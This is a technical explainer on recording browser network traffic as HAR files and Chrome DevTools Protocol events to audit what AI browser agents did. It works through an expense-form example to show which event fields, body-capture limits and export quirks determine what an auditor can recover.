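# HAR files and DevTools-protocol network capture as audit trails for browser agents

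## What a browser network log is and why it is kept for agents

A browser network log records the messages a web browser exchanged with servers during a session, including which addresses it contacted, what it sent to and received from each, and when. Web developers have long used these logs to find out why a page is slow or broken. Browser agents are AI systems that operate a web browser to carry out tasks for a person or organisation. Their operators can keep the same logs as an audit trail, a record from which someone else can later establish what happened, when, and who did it. For Chromium browsers such as Chrome, the log is built from events provided by the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the message interface through which a program observes and controls the browser. The usual format for storing and sharing the log is the HTTP Archive (HAR) file, which lists requests and responses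 in JSON, a text format for structured data.

Suppose an agent changes the phone number in a customer's account and clicks the save button. The agent software then takes a screenshot that shows the word "Saved". The browser has sent three requests. The first sends the new number to the site's server, the second fetches the account details again from the same server, and the third reports the click and the page's address to an outside analytics company. Nothing on the screen shows the third request. The screenshot also doesn't prove that the first one succeeded, because a script on the page can display "Saved" before the server has answered or after it has refused the change.

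Agent sessions ordinarily include requests to outside companies. *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, holds traces from 1,224 agent runs (eight models, 153 tasks each). It classifies 177,687 requests that used HTTP methods normally meant for submitting or changing data, excluding the final request that would have completed a task. Third-party tracking and advertising made up 57.1% of these requests. Another 41.5% were checks by content-delivery networks and queries that only read data despite using one of these methods. Only 464 requests (0.26%) contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and manual inspection found that none of those committed anything irreversible. An auditor reading such a log will therefore find mostly traffic that has little to do with the task, and will have to search for the request that mattered.

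The agent software usually also keeps an action log, a list of the clicks, keystrokes and tool calls it issued. For the session above, that log might contain one click on the save button and none of the three requests. Action logs also differ between products. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of how well web agents withstand attacks, notes that agents expose different internal states and logging formats, which can bias comparisons, and that closed commercial agents may expose no internal stages at all. The study therefore measures effects on the web page itself, which works when the evaluator controls the page. An organisation whose agent works on other people's sites lacks that control. The browser is the nearest place where it can observe the agent without relying on the agent's own log, provided it runs the browser or can get the network log from whoever does.

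Evaluators already use network records to judge web agents. In the benchmark *WebRetriever* (2026), the AI judge's instructions list a simplified log of network requests, the final screenshot and the ordered list of addresses visited. The judge checks the requests for signs of searches, filters and form submissions, and the screenshot for the final state of the page. It must weigh all three together, but one may settle a requirement if it is clear enough alone.

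### Requests, responses and login secrets

Browsers and servers exchange messages under the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), defines two kinds of message, requests and responses. A request has a target address and a method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something. A response has a status code, such as 200 for success or 403 for a refusal. Both can carry a body and headers, which are named fields describing the message. A request body holds data sent to the server, such as form fields, JSON or an uploaded file. In the "Saved" example, the new phone number is in the body of the first request, and the response's status code shows whether the server accepted it.

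The standard also limits what a log of these messages can prove. HTTP defines the messages but not what happens behind the server's interface, so a 200 response is good evidence that the server accepted the change but weaker evidence that the database now holds the new number. Fielding and colleagues define a "user agent" as any program that initiates a request, whether or not a person is present. A request from an AI agent can look identical to one from a person using the same browser.

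HTTP is stateless, so each request can be understood in isolation. A server therefore needs some way to recognise a visitor who has already logged in, and most use cookies. In an example from the revised specification, *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), the server's response includes the header `Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42`, and the browser returns `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` with later requests to that site. A value like this is called a session token when it serves as proof of an earlier login. The server uses it to look up the session and treats whoever presents it as the logged-in user. Bingler and colleagues warn that encrypting and signing a cookie's contents does not stop an attacker from moving the cookie to another browser or replaying it later. A log that includes the header may therefore contain a working login until the session ends.

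Bearer tokens create the same problem. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The token normally travels in a request header that begins `Authorization: Bearer`. A client may also put it in a form body or in the URL, though Jones and Hardt advise against the URL, partly because URLs so often end up in logs. The server typically issues the token in a response body, so anyone searching a network log for secrets has at least four places to check.

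Network eavesdroppers cannot read most of this, because browsers and servers normally encrypt their connection with a protocol called TLS. The browser, as one end of that connection, has each request before encryption and each response after decryption, and its developer tools record these readable versions. For *DIFFAUDIT*, a privacy audit of popular online services, Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues (2024) captured traffic from both phone apps and websites. To read the app traffic, they took administrator control of an Android phone, installed their own certificate on it, saved the encryption keys, and used further techniques against apps that resist interception. Some of the traffic remained encrypted even then. For the same services' websites, they opened the Network panel in Chrome and exported a file.

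### CDP events and HAR files

The Chrome DevTools team, which maintains CDP, divides the protocol into domains, each with commands that a program can send and events that the browser generates. Commands and events are both JSON objects. The *Network Domain* covers requests and responses, including their headers, bodies and timing. A recorder, the program that listens to browser events and writes the network log, receives these events while the page is still working. A single request normally produces several events. The same domain includes commands to delete cookies and turn off network tracking, so a program that can watch the browser through CDP can also change its state. The newest version of the protocol changes frequently and has no guarantee of backwards compatibility, so a recorder may need repair after a browser update.

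A recorder assembles a HAR file from such events. It groups the events that belong to one request into an entry, which contains the request and its response. *chrome har*, an open-source tool, does this conversion from CDP data. A HAR file made this way contains only what the recorder received, and it can easily omit some of that, because each event has to fit into the format's fields. Where no field exists, the recorder can drop the information or put it in a custom field, which other programs are supposed to ignore.

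The fields reflect the format's origin in performance work. Steve Souders, a web performance specialist, wanted an archive of how fast the web's pages had been over the years, so he needed a way to save everything a page load fetched. He introduced Simon Perkins of HttpWatch, a commercial traffic inspector, to Jan Odvarko, the main developer of the network panel in Firebug, a debugging add-on for Firefox (Souders, 2009, *HTTP Archive Specification*). The two developed a common export format, took the name HAR from Souders, and announced it on 19 October 2009. Odvarko announced version 1.2 in July 2010 (Odvarko, 2010, *HAR 1.2 released*). Its new fields included the server's IP address, the encoding of response bodies and the time spent setting up encryption.

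The Web Performance Working Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, then drafted a formal specification. The draft now carries the warning "DO NOT USE" and a note that the group never published it and has abandoned it. Work had slowed by February 2013, when Davies (2013), who was writing a HAR generator, asked on the group's mailing list whether anyone was still working on the draft, which had not changed since August. Three years later Nassri (2016), in *HTTP/2 + HAR v1.3*, was collecting proposed improvements and offered to donate the collection to any official group that would oversee it. The working group's W3C page does not list HAR among its specifications or past deliverables. In the format's discussion group, *HTTP Archive Specification*, the only new conversation since May 2020 is a question from 2025 about the licence for version 1.2.

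People still use HAR despite this, and Firefox's *HAR* notes for developers describe it as a format that all the main browsers support. But without a maintained standard, two programs can write the same session differently, which matters more for an audit trail than for a speed test. *The Sad State of HAR* (ericlaw, 2015) reported that none of the four major browsers of the time wrote the format correctly. Internet Explorer produced the wrong file type, and Chrome's "Save as HAR with content" left out the content. The browser makers had fixed some of these bugs by 2017. But version 1.2 of the specification still provides no way to encode a binary request body, such as an uploaded image, or messages on a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that browser and server can exchange messages in both directions. Both gaps were among the 2015 complaints, and an agent that uploads files or edits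 shared documents can run into either.

### An earlier use as audit evidence

Investigators used HAR files to check companies' conduct before anyone needed them to audit AI agents. Figueira and colleagues examined whether Duolingo, Minecraft, Quizlet, Roblox, TikTok and YouTube treated young users' data in line with US federal and Californian privacy law. They set up child, adolescent and adult profiles on each service and recorded traffic while creating the accounts, while logged in, and while logged out. They cleared the browser's stored data between website recordings. They also ticked "Preserve logs" in Chrome's Network panel, which keeps earlier requests in the list when the browser moves to a new page, and exported each recording as a HAR file.

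They then extracted the type of data in each outgoing request and its destination. Website, phone and desktop traffic together came to 440,513 outgoing requests to 964 domains. Before logged-out visitors had given an age or consented to anything, all the services collected identifiers and personal information from them, and all but one shared such data with third-party advertising and tracking services.

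The destinations in that result are more certain than the data types. Each destination comes directly from the address in the file, but the data types are an interpretation, because the researchers had GPT-4 sort raw field names into legal categories. In a sample they had checked by hand, 87% of the labels GPT-4 assigned at their chosen confidence threshold were correct. A person auditing an agent must make a similar interpretation whenever a request body contains a field with a cryptic name.

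Figueira and colleagues also had advantages that an agent's auditor often lacks. They operated the services by hand, so they knew which actions they had taken. They made the recordings themselves and had no reason to suspect anyone of editing them. They used accounts they had created for the purpose, so a leaked login would have done little damage.

### Four tests for a network log

A log's value as evidence of an agent's conduct depends on its completeness, whether an auditor can attribute its requests to actions, its integrity, and the confidentiality of its contents. A log can do well on one of these and badly on another.

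A complete log contains every message that the browser sent and received during the session, with its contents. A log can lack whole requests, for instance when the recorder watched one tab and the request left from another. It can also have every entry but lack parts of them, sometimes on purpose. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) used 108 HAR files captured from 18 live websites and kept only the headers, to reduce storage and to avoid collecting users' content. That was sensible for a study of how websites' interfaces behave. A headers-only log of the "Saved" session would show that the browser submitted something to the site, but not the phone number.

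Attribution means tying a request to the action that caused it. The click on the save button triggered all three requests in the example, but the agent's task called for only one of them. Other requests in the same minutes might come from a timer on the page, a second tab, or a person who briefly took over the browser. HTTP does not require a request to refer to a click, so the auditor has to find the link in the timing, the action log, or what the browser reports about the script that started the request.

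An auditor needs to know that the recorder captured the browser's activity accurately and that nobody has changed the file since. HAR is plain text, so anyone with a text editor can delete an entry or change a time, and the W3C draft defines no signature or checksum field that would expose the edit. Saving the raw CDP events instead does not solve this by itself, since they are text too. If the agent software is also the recorder, the log is not independent of the system being audited.

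Confidentiality concerns who can read the log and what they could do with it. The privacy section of the W3C draft is a single sentence advising browsers to notify the user that the file may contain sensitive data before transferring it to anyone else. In 2023 attackers took session tokens from HAR files that customers had uploaded to the support system of Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms. Deleting headers and bodies lowers that risk but makes the log less complete. In the "Saved" session, a careful operator might want to remove the customer's new phone number because it is personal data, but it is also the auditor's best evidence that the agent submitted the right number.

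## A form submission followed through the DevTools protocol

An agent has to file a client lunch on a company's expense site. It fills in a form and clicks the submit button, and a script on the page sends the amount, the date and the note "Lunch with two clients, Lyon" to the server as JSON. The server creates the expense and replies with its number, EXP-2291. The agent then attaches the restaurant's PDF invoice using a second form. This is an ordinary HTML form, so the browser sends it without any script, as a multipart request (one whose body has a separate part for each text field or file). The server then redirects the tab to the company's staff portal on another domain.

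To record the submission, a recorder sends the command `Network.enable` to a target, which is anything CDP can attach to separately, such as a tab. The browser delivers network events only after that, so the recorder has to send the command before the agent opens the expense site. Several of the command's optional settings are size limits that affect how much of the note and the server's reply the recorder can collect.

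### The events for the JSON note

The first event is `requestWillBeSent`. An invented and shortened example for the note might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "Network.requestWillBeSent",
  "params": {
    "requestId": "4120.17",
    "documentURL": "https://expenses.example/new",
    "request": {
      "url": "https://expenses.example/api/expenses",
      "method": "POST",
      "headers": { "Content-Type": "application/json" },
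      "hasPostData": true,
      "postData": "{\"amount\":184.5,\"note\":\"Lunch with two clients, Lyon\"}"
    },
    "timestamp": 8421.300,
    "wallTime": 1796119200.120,
    "type": "Fetch"
  }
}
```

The full event also identifies the frame and includes fields about what started the request. According to the Chrome DevTools documentation, the event fires when the page is about to send the request, so on its own it is evidence that the browser prepared the note, but not that the server received it.

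The two times use different clocks. `wallTime` is UTC time in seconds since 1970, here 10:00:00.12 on 1 December 2026. `timestamp` counts seconds from an arbitrary starting point and never runs backwards. Later events for the same request have only a `timestamp`, so the recorder has to convert it to UTC. If loading finishes at 8421.750, 0.45 seconds after the request, the UTC time is 10:00:00.57. The response data can include another UTC time, `responseTime`. The protocol's definition file, from Chromium (2017), the open-source project behind Chrome, gives this type of value in seconds. However, Chromium's network handler, the browser code that produces many of these events, fills it in with milliseconds.

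The headers in `requestWillBeSent` are provisional because the browser's network stack has not yet added its own. The network handler fills in the `Referer` header, which gives the address of the page the request came from, ahead of time. According to a comment in the code, the stack normally adds this header later, "so we have to fake it here".

A second event, `requestWillBeSentExtraInfo`, contains the raw headers that the browser will send. These normally include the `Cookie` header, which contains the agent's session token. Without this event, an auditor may be unable to tell which login the agent used to file the expense.

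The same event lists the cookies that the browser could have attached to the request, and gives a reason for each one it held back. Suppose the site had marked its session cookie `SameSite=Strict`, which tells the browser not to send it with requests that come from other sites. If a page on the staff portal submitted the expense, the list would show the cookie with the reason `SameSiteStrict`. An auditor could then see why the server had refused the request as not logged in, and wouldn't mistake the refusal for an error by the agent. The list can be incomplete, however, because the network handler leaves out cookies that the browser blocked for reasons it doesn't report through the protocol, according to another comment in the handler.

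When the server answers, the browser generates a `responseReceived` event. For the note, this event contains the status code 201 (created), the response headers, the content type and usually the server's IP address. On an encrypted connection, it can also include details from the server's certificate, such as the issuer and the name it was issued to, which help an auditor confirm that the note went to the company's real expense site. Other fields show whether the response came from the browser's disk cache or a service worker (a script that a site installs in the browser) instead of the server.

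`responseReceivedExtraInfo` adds the raw response headers and a list of any cookies the browser refused to store, again with reasons. If the server had renewed the agent's session in this response and the browser had rejected the new cookie, the invoice upload might have failed a moment later, and this event would show why.

The status code in `responseReceivedExtraInfo` can also be more accurate than the one in `responseReceived`. When the browser asks whether its stored copy of a page is still current and the server answers 304 (not modified), `responseReceived` has the status 200 and `responseReceivedExtraInfo` has 304.

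The difference matters more when a response fails the browser's cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) check, which controls whether a page may read a response from another site. Suppose a script uploaded the invoice to a separate storage domain, and the response lacked the header that lets the expense page read it. The page would get an error, and the recorder would receive no `responseReceived` event. The storage server might still have saved the file, because a browser can often send a multipart request to another site without first checking whether that site allows it. The status code in `responseReceivedExtraInfo` could be the only sign in the event stream that the server had accepted the upload.

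As the response body arrives, the browser sends a `dataReceived` event for each chunk, with the chunk's length and the number of bytes that crossed the network, which is smaller if the server compressed the data. The final event is either `loadingFinished`, with the total number of bytes received, or `loadingFailed`, with an error message. These counts cover only downloaded data, and the events include no equivalent count for the body of an ordinary upload.

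The server may have acted on a request even if the browser reports a `loadingFailed` event. If the agent software closes the tab too early, the event's `canceled` field may be true, but the server could already have received the whole form. When the browser blocked the request, the event can include a reason. `csp` normally means that the page's security policy stopped the browser from contacting the address. `corp-not-same-origin` means that the browser withheld a response it had already received, so the server had processed the request at least far enough to answer it.

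### Missing and out-of-order events

All the events for the note have the same `requestId`, which the recorder uses to group them. It can't rely on their order, because the two ExtraInfo events come from the network stack, separately from the events they supplement, and the protocol doesn't guarantee which of a pair arrives first. The recorder may therefore receive the note's cookies before it has any record of the note, and has to keep them until the matching `requestWillBeSent` arrives. If it discards events with an unfamiliar ID, it will lose the raw headers of some requests and keep those of others, depending only on timing.

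Some requests have no ExtraInfo events. For example, CDP reports requests for `data:` URLs, but these contain their content in the address itself, so the network stack has no raw headers to report. The `hasExtraInfo` field in `responseReceived` shows whether the browser has sent or will send the additional events, which helps a recorder decide whether to wait. The field is experimental, and a similar one for redirects, `redirectHasExtraInfo`, is less dependable. In one version of the network handler, the function that reports some kinds of request always sets `redirectHasExtraInfo` to false, next to a reminder to fill it in properly.

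A recorder that doesn't wait for the event can save the entry without cookies, but waiting indefinitely leaves the entry unfinished if the event never arrives. A reasonable compromise is to wait for a limited time and then save the entry with a note that the raw headers are missing. Without that note, an auditor who finds no `Cookie` header can't tell whether the agent was logged out or the recorder missed the event.

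### The invoice upload and its redirect

The server answers the upload with status 303, which directs the browser to fetch another page with a GET request. The main events are:

1. `requestWillBeSent` for the POST that uploads the invoice.
2. A second `requestWillBeSent`, for the GET to the staff portal. It has the same `requestId`, and its `redirectResponse` field contains the 303 response to the upload.
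3. `responseReceived`, with status 200, for the portal page.
4. `dataReceived` and `loadingFinished`, also for the portal page.

The upload has no `responseReceived` event of its own, and its status and response headers appear only in the event that reports the next request. According to Chromium's definition file, a `requestId` does not identify the individual HTTP requests within one network request. This matters mostly for redirects.

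If a recorder keeps one row per `requestId` and overwrites it whenever a new event arrives, its log will show that the agent opened the staff portal but will no longer contain the POST with the invoice. To keep both requests, the recorder has to copy the 303 into the first entry when it finds a `redirectResponse`, close that entry, and start a second one under the same ID.

The ExtraInfo events complicate this further because the upload and the portal page can each have a pair, and all four events share a `requestId` and lack a separate field for the address. The recorder has to assign them by order of arrival, but it may receive the portal request's cookies before the event that reports the request itself. A mistake could put the portal's session cookie in the expense site's entry, so that the log wrongly showed the agent sending its portal login to the expense site.

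### Request bodies

The note is short, so its full text appears in the `postData` field of `requestWillBeSent`. If the agent had pasted a long email thread into the note, the event might have `hasPostData` set to true but no `postData`, because the browser omits a body that is too long. An auditor therefore can't assume that a missing `postData` field means an empty form. The recorder can set the maximum body size, in bytes, with the `maxPostDataSize` setting of `Network.enable`.

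For a longer body, the recorder has to send a separate `getRequestPostData` command with the `requestId`. The reply contains the body as a string. In the newest version of the protocol, the reply also has a field that shows whether the browser encoded the string as base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Older versions lack this field, so a recorder written for them may save the encoded string as if it were the text the agent sent.

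The command leaves files out of multipart requests. For the invoice form, it can return text fields, such as the expense number and a description, but not the PDF. The log still shows that the browser sent a multipart form to the site's upload address, which is good evidence of an upload. It does not show whether the agent attached the restaurant's invoice, last month's invoice or a confidential contract. There is also no documented guarantee that the file's name will be kept, and a name would be weak evidence anyway, since anyone can rename a file.

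The recorder may not get even the text fields from the event. When a form submission loads a new page, the network handler sets `hasPostData` to true, then adds the body only if it can extract it. The protocol now marks `postData` as deprecated. Its replacement, `postDataEntries`, splits the body into pieces, but the field is experimental and the bytes in each piece are optional, so it may not contain the file either.

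If the raw headers include `Content-Length`, the size of the whole body, an auditor can do a partial check by comparing it with the size of the PDF the agent was supposed to attach. The body should be slightly larger than the file, because it also contains the text fields and the markers between parts. A 90-kilobyte body can't contain a 2-megabyte invoice unless something compressed the file first. A matching size proves much less, since two different invoices can easily be about the same size. For stronger evidence, the operator can have the software that supplies the file compute a cryptographic hash (a short value that changes if the file does) and save it with the network log. An auditor could then compare it with the hash of the copy on the expense site.

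If a site's script instead encoded the PDF as base64 inside a JSON message, the request would not be multipart, so the omission would not apply and the body could contain the entire invoice. The body would probably exceed the recorder's `maxPostDataSize`, though, in which case the recorder would need `getRequestPostData` to obtain it. An operator can't know in advance which kind of upload an unfamiliar site uses, so a test on one site is weak evidence of what the recorder will capture on another.

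The browser also doesn't keep request bodies indefinitely. An old change to Chromium's *DevTools* code fixed a crash caused by the browser removing stored POST data without updating its count of free space. Request bodies were therefore held in limited storage, and the browser could discard them. It's safest for a recorder to ask for a long body as soon as it learns that one exists.

### Response bodies

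The server's reply to the note contains the expense number, EXP-2291, which an auditor could use to find the expense in the company's records. None of the events described so far includes this number. To get it, the recorder has to send `getResponseBody` with the `requestId` once loading has finished, and the browser returns the body if it still has it.

In `Network.enable`, `maxTotalBufferSize` limits the total size of the bodies the browser keeps, and `maxResourceBufferSize` limits the size of any single one. In an old code review, Chromium developers set these to 10,000,000 and 5,000,000 bytes for when the developer tools were connected to a remote device. With limits like those, a few large downloads could fill the space, and a reply of a hundred bytes might be lost along with them. The recorder would still have an entry for the note with status 201, but not the expense number.

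Navigation can also cause a recorder to lose response bodies. Chrome displays pages in processes called renderers, normally using different ones for different sites, and by default it stores response bodies in the renderer. When the invoice form sends the tab from the expense site to the staff portal, the browser can switch to a new renderer, and the stored reply to the note can disappear with the old one. A recorder that waits until the end of the session to collect the bodies may find that most are gone. Collecting each body as soon as `loadingFinished` arrives usually works here because the agent spends several seconds attaching the invoice, but it can still fail if a page moves to another site the moment it receives its reply.

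To solve this, Chromium's developers added durable messages, copies of response bodies stored outside the renderer, in the browser's network service. When the feature is on, `getResponseBody` looks in this store first, then among bodies that the network handler holds itself, and otherwise passes the request on. Chromium's *devtools_durable_msg.cc* (2025), a source file for the store, allows retrieval only once a body is complete, so the store can't supply the first half of an interrupted response. Each time more data arrives, the code reports its size to an accounting component, which can delete the stored body, so the code then checks whether the body still exists.

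`Network.enable` has an `enableDurableMessages` setting that turns the feature on. It is off by default and also requires `maxTotalBufferSize`. The newest documentation lists this setting as deprecated in favour of a separate command, `configureDurableMessages`, because the old approach can cause a deadlock. To avoid missing anything, a recorder can pause a new target and later send a command to let it run. If the recorder waits for a reply to `Network.enable` before sending that command, each side can end up waiting for the other.

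The replacement command is also experimental, and it does nothing unless the recorder sets `maxTotalBufferSize`. Selenium, a browser automation tool, publishes code for individual versions of the protocol. Its *Class ConfigureDurableMessagesCommandSettings* documents the command for version 146, and *Class ConfigureDurableMessagesCommandResponse* documents it for version 153. A recorder that works with several browser versions should check which form each one supports.

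The main drawback is memory use. In a code review about measuring it, Jose (2026), in *[Durable Messages] Report aggregate memory usage via UMA*, told another Chromium developer that the stored bodies might exceed 500 MiB in total, because they accumulate across renderers and page loads. Jose also asked about monitoring the total during a Finch experiment, Google's term for testing a browser feature on some users. An operator running many agents on one server would have to allow for that memory or set a lower limit and accept losing some bodies. According to the documentation, durable storage covers only response bodies, so a long note still has to be collected promptly.

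A recorder can also avoid relying on the browser's storage. The experimental command `streamResourceContent` returns the part of a response the browser has already buffered, and from then on each `dataReceived` event includes the data itself. The recorder can write the data to disk as it arrives, so it still has the first part of the response if the connection breaks. It has to send the command for each request before the response finishes.

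### What an auditor could recover

The table assumes that the recorder enabled network events before the agent opened the expense site and handled the redirect correctly.

| Question about the submission | Could the auditor answer it? | Evidence and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the browser send the note and the invoice form, and when? | Yes | Both `requestWillBeSent` events have the address, method and UTC time |
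| What did the note say? | Usually | `postData` has the text if the note was short; otherwise the recorder needed `getRequestPostData` while the browser still had the body |
| Which text fields accompanied the invoice? | Usually | `getRequestPostData` can return them without the file |
| Did the agent upload a file? | Very probably | The log shows a multipart POST to the upload address, and a large `Content-Length` supports this |
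| Was it the right PDF? | No | A wrong size can rule a file out, but confirming the right one takes a hash or the server's copy |
| Which login did the agent use? | Usually | The session cookie is in the raw request headers, if the ExtraInfo event arrived |
| How did the server answer? | Yes, if an answer arrived | `responseReceived` has the 201 for the note; `redirectResponse` has the 303 for the invoice |
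| What number did the expense get? | Only if the recorder saved the reply | The recorder had to fetch the body before the browser discarded it, use durable storage or stream the response |
| Did the company's system store the invoice? | No | The 303 is consistent with success, but confirming it takes the expense site's own records |

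## The same submission as a HAR entry

When someone exports the expense session from the Network panel of DevTools, Chrome's built-in developer tools, DevTools turns the events it has collected into a HAR file. The note gets one entry. The invoice upload and the staff portal get one each, because DevTools keeps a redirected request as a separate record instead of overwriting it. The entry for the note might look like this (again invented and shortened):

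```json
{
  "startedDateTime": "2026-12-01T10:00:00.120Z",
  "time": 450,
  "request": {
    "method": "POST",
    "url": "https://expenses.example/api/expenses",
    "httpVersion": "http/2.0",
    "headers": [
      { "name": "content-type", "value": "application/json" },
      { "name": "content-length", "value": "54" },
      { "name": "cookie", "value": "session=8c1f" }
    ],
    "queryString": [],
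    "cookies": [{ "name": "session", "value": "8c1f" }],
    "headersSize": -1,
    "bodySize": 54,
    "postData": {
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"amount\":184.5,\"note\":\"Lunch with two clients, Lyon\"}"
    }
  },
  "response": {
    "status": 201,
    "statusText": "",
    "httpVersion": "http/2.0",
    "headers": [{ "name": "content-type", "value": "application/json" }],
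    "cookies": [],
    "content": {
      "size": 21,
      "mimeType": "application/json",
      "text": "{\"number\":\"EXP-2291\"}"
    },
    "redirectURL": "",
    "headersSize": -1,
    "bodySize": -1,
    "_transferSize": 212,
    "_error": null
  },
  "cache": {},
  "timings": {
    "blocked": 4, "dns": -1, "connect": -1, "ssl": -1,
    "send": 1, "wait": 440, "receive": 5
  },
  "serverIPAddress": "203.0.113.20",
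  "connection": "443",
  "_connectionId": "5120",
  "_initiator": { "type": "script" },
  "_resourceType": "fetch"
}
```

The fields that start with an underscore are Chrome's additions, and the rest are part of HAR 1.2. The example includes the agent's session cookie, which Chrome removes unless the user chooses to export sensitive data.

Most of the standard fields repeat what the events contained. DevTools merges the ExtraInfo events into the entry, so `headers` has the raw request headers if they arrived, and `status` has the more accurate status code. `startedDateTime` is when the browser learned of the request, which can be slightly before the request was dispatched. According to the Chromium commit that introduced this rule, earlier exports started from the dispatch and left out the time a request spent in the queue.

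Some standard fields are less useful than their names suggest. The W3C draft describes `connection` as a unique ID for the network connection, such as the client's port number. Chromium's code for building entries fills it with the server's port, which is 443 for nearly every encrypted site, so an auditor who wants to know which requests shared a connection needs Chrome's own `_connectionId`. The same code always leaves `cache` empty, even when the response came from the browser's cache.

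The file also has a `creator` field, where Chrome writes the name "WebInspector" and a WebKit version number. The draft provides an optional `browser` field for the browser's name and version, but Chrome doesn't use it. An auditor has to get the agent's Chrome version from a request's `User-Agent` header, which normally contains at least the major version number.

### Chrome's additional fields

| Field | Contents | Use in an audit |
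|---|---|---|
| `_initiator` | What started the request, sometimes with an address, a line number or the chain of script functions involved | `script` shows that code on the page sent the note |
| `_resourceType` | The kind of request, such as `document`, `fetch` or `image` | Separates page loads from requests made by scripts |
| `_fromCache` | `memory` or `disk`; absent if the response didn't come from the cache | Shows that the browser didn't need to contact the server |
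| `_transferSize` | Bytes received over the network, including headers | Gives a download size when `bodySize` is -1 |
| `_error` | The browser's description of a failure, or `null` | Helps explain an entry with no usable response |

Chrome adds other fields for WebSocket messages and for requests that involve a service worker.

The `_initiator` field is helpful for the note but probably less so for the invoice, which an ordinary HTML form submitted without a script. Basques and Emelianova's *Network features reference* includes both following a link and typing an address under "other", so an entry with that value doesn't show which of these the agent did.

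The W3C draft requires custom field names to start with an underscore and programs to ignore such fields unless the same tool wrote the file. Chrome can therefore use its own additions when it loads one of its exports, but another company's viewer should skip them. If the expense list came from the disk cache, that viewer would show a normal 200 response, and an auditor might conclude that the agent had fetched fresh data from the server. An auditor's own script can read the extra fields, but it should check `creator` first, since another tool could use the same name for something else.

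### Calculating the size of a body

Suppose the agent later corrects the note with a request whose whole body is `{"note":"£4,200"}`. The body has 17 characters. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding on the web, the pound sign takes two bytes and the other 16 characters take one each, so `bodySize` is 18, and the `Content-Length` header should be 18 too. A script that counted characters instead of bytes would report a mismatch, which might lead an auditor to suspect that someone had edited the body.

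Chrome calculates `bodySize` from the text that DevTools has, so the value isn't an independent measurement of what the browser sent. According to a comment in the source file, the result will be wrong if the original body was not in UTF-8. For example, the pound sign takes one byte in Windows-1252 but two in UTF-8.

The difference can be much larger for the invoice. The text DevTools receives doesn't include the PDF, so a 2-megabyte upload can have a `bodySize` of a few hundred bytes. `Content-Length` is the better guide to the upload's size. If DevTools splits the form into separate fields, it replaces the file's contents with "(binary)" and gives each field only a name and a value, with no separate place for the filename.

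A long note can cause a different error. Chromium's DevTools network manager asks the browser to include request bodies of up to 64 KiB in the original event. DevTools fetches longer ones when it needs them, which may not be until the export. If it can't get the text, the entry has no `postData` and a `bodySize` of 0, just like a request with an empty body. The W3C draft reserves -1 for unavailable sizes, but Chrome doesn't use it here. An entry with a `bodySize` of 0 and a `Content-Length` of 70,000 has almost certainly lost its body.

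Binary bodies outside multipart forms are also recorded unreliably. Even when CDP marks a body as base64, the network manager reads the string but not the marker. An auditor could find a long run of letters and digits in `postData` with nothing to indicate that it encodes an image.

Chrome calculates a response's `bodySize` by subtracting the length of the header text from the number of bytes received. HTTP/2 sends headers in a compressed binary form, so there is no header text to measure, and both `headersSize` and `bodySize` are -1 in the example. `content.size` is 21, the length of the decoded reply, so the response was not empty.

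### Calculating the time

By the time the agent sends the correction, its earlier connection to the expense site has closed, and the browser has to open another. The entry has these timings, in milliseconds:

| `blocked` | `dns` | `connect` | `ssl` | `send` | `wait` | `receive` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | -1 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 140 | 4 |

The value of -1 means that a step didn't apply. Here the browser already knew the server's IP address and didn't have to look it up. The 30 ms for `connect` includes the 20 ms in `ssl`, which is the time spent setting up encryption. The total is therefore:

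5 + 30 + 1 + 140 + 4 = 180 ms

A script that adds up every value in the table gets 199. If it skips the -1 but still adds `ssl`, it gets 200. The W3C draft makes the second mistake easy, because it defines `time` as the sum of all timings except those of -1. Only its description of `ssl` mentions that `connect` already includes the `ssl` time. Chrome's code leaves `ssl` out of the sum, with a comment explaining that this avoids counting it twice.

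The timings also help an auditor compare the file with the company's server log. The browser finished sending the correction about 36 ms after `startedDateTime` (5 + 30 + 1), so the server's log entry should be timestamped around then or slightly later, if the two clocks agree.

The `blocked` time can be misleading when a request fails. If Chromium's exporter has no details about the later steps, it records the whole duration as `blocked`, which the W3C draft defines as time spent waiting for a network connection. For example, one of the exporter's tests creates a request that ends after five seconds without a response, and checks that `blocked` is 5,000 ms. If the agent software closed the tab while waiting for the expense site, the entry could therefore suggest that the correction had never left the browser, even though the server had already received it.

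### Information that the export leaves out

Chrome leaves the URL fragment, the part after a `#`, out of each request's address in the HAR file. The W3C draft requires this, and browsers don't send the fragment to the server. But some sites use it to record which item is on the screen. If the agent opened `https://expenses.example/app#/expenses/EXP-2291`, the request's address would end at `app`, and the auditor couldn't tell which expense the agent had viewed. The fragment can still appear in the page's `title` field, which Chrome fills with the page's full address.

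The `cookies` list for a request contains only the cookies the browser sent. Chromium's DevTools also stores CDP's list of blocked cookies, but the exporter doesn't include it. If the `SameSite=Strict` rule blocked a session cookie, the request would therefore look much the same in the file as one from an agent that had never logged in.

Response cookies have the opposite problem, because DevTools takes them from the `Set-Cookie` header without removing those the browser refused to store. An auditor might therefore see a renewed session cookie in the response to the note and assume the agent used it for the invoice, although the browser had rejected it.

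DevTools also stores a user-gesture flag, which shows whether the browser linked a request to an action such as a click, but the export omits it. The flag could help distinguish a deliberate submission from one started by a timer on the page. It would not distinguish an agent from a person, because agent software can produce clicks that the browser treats as real.

The HAR file also doesn't preserve the separate CDP events. An entry doesn't show whether its headers came from an ExtraInfo event or are only provisional, so a missing `Cookie` header is ambiguous. Chrome can include in `_initiator` the ID of the request that caused another one, for example when the browser checks with a storage site before uploading a file there. But entries don't contain their own request IDs, so the auditor has to match the two requests by URL and time. Entries also omit the server's certificate details, leaving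 only the URL and IP address to identify the server.

DevTools lets a user replace a site's response headers or content with local versions. An optional column in the Network panel shows where this has happened, but the HAR exporter has no corresponding field. Someone who receives only the HAR file has no direct way to tell that a response was altered in the browser.

### How DevTools adds response text

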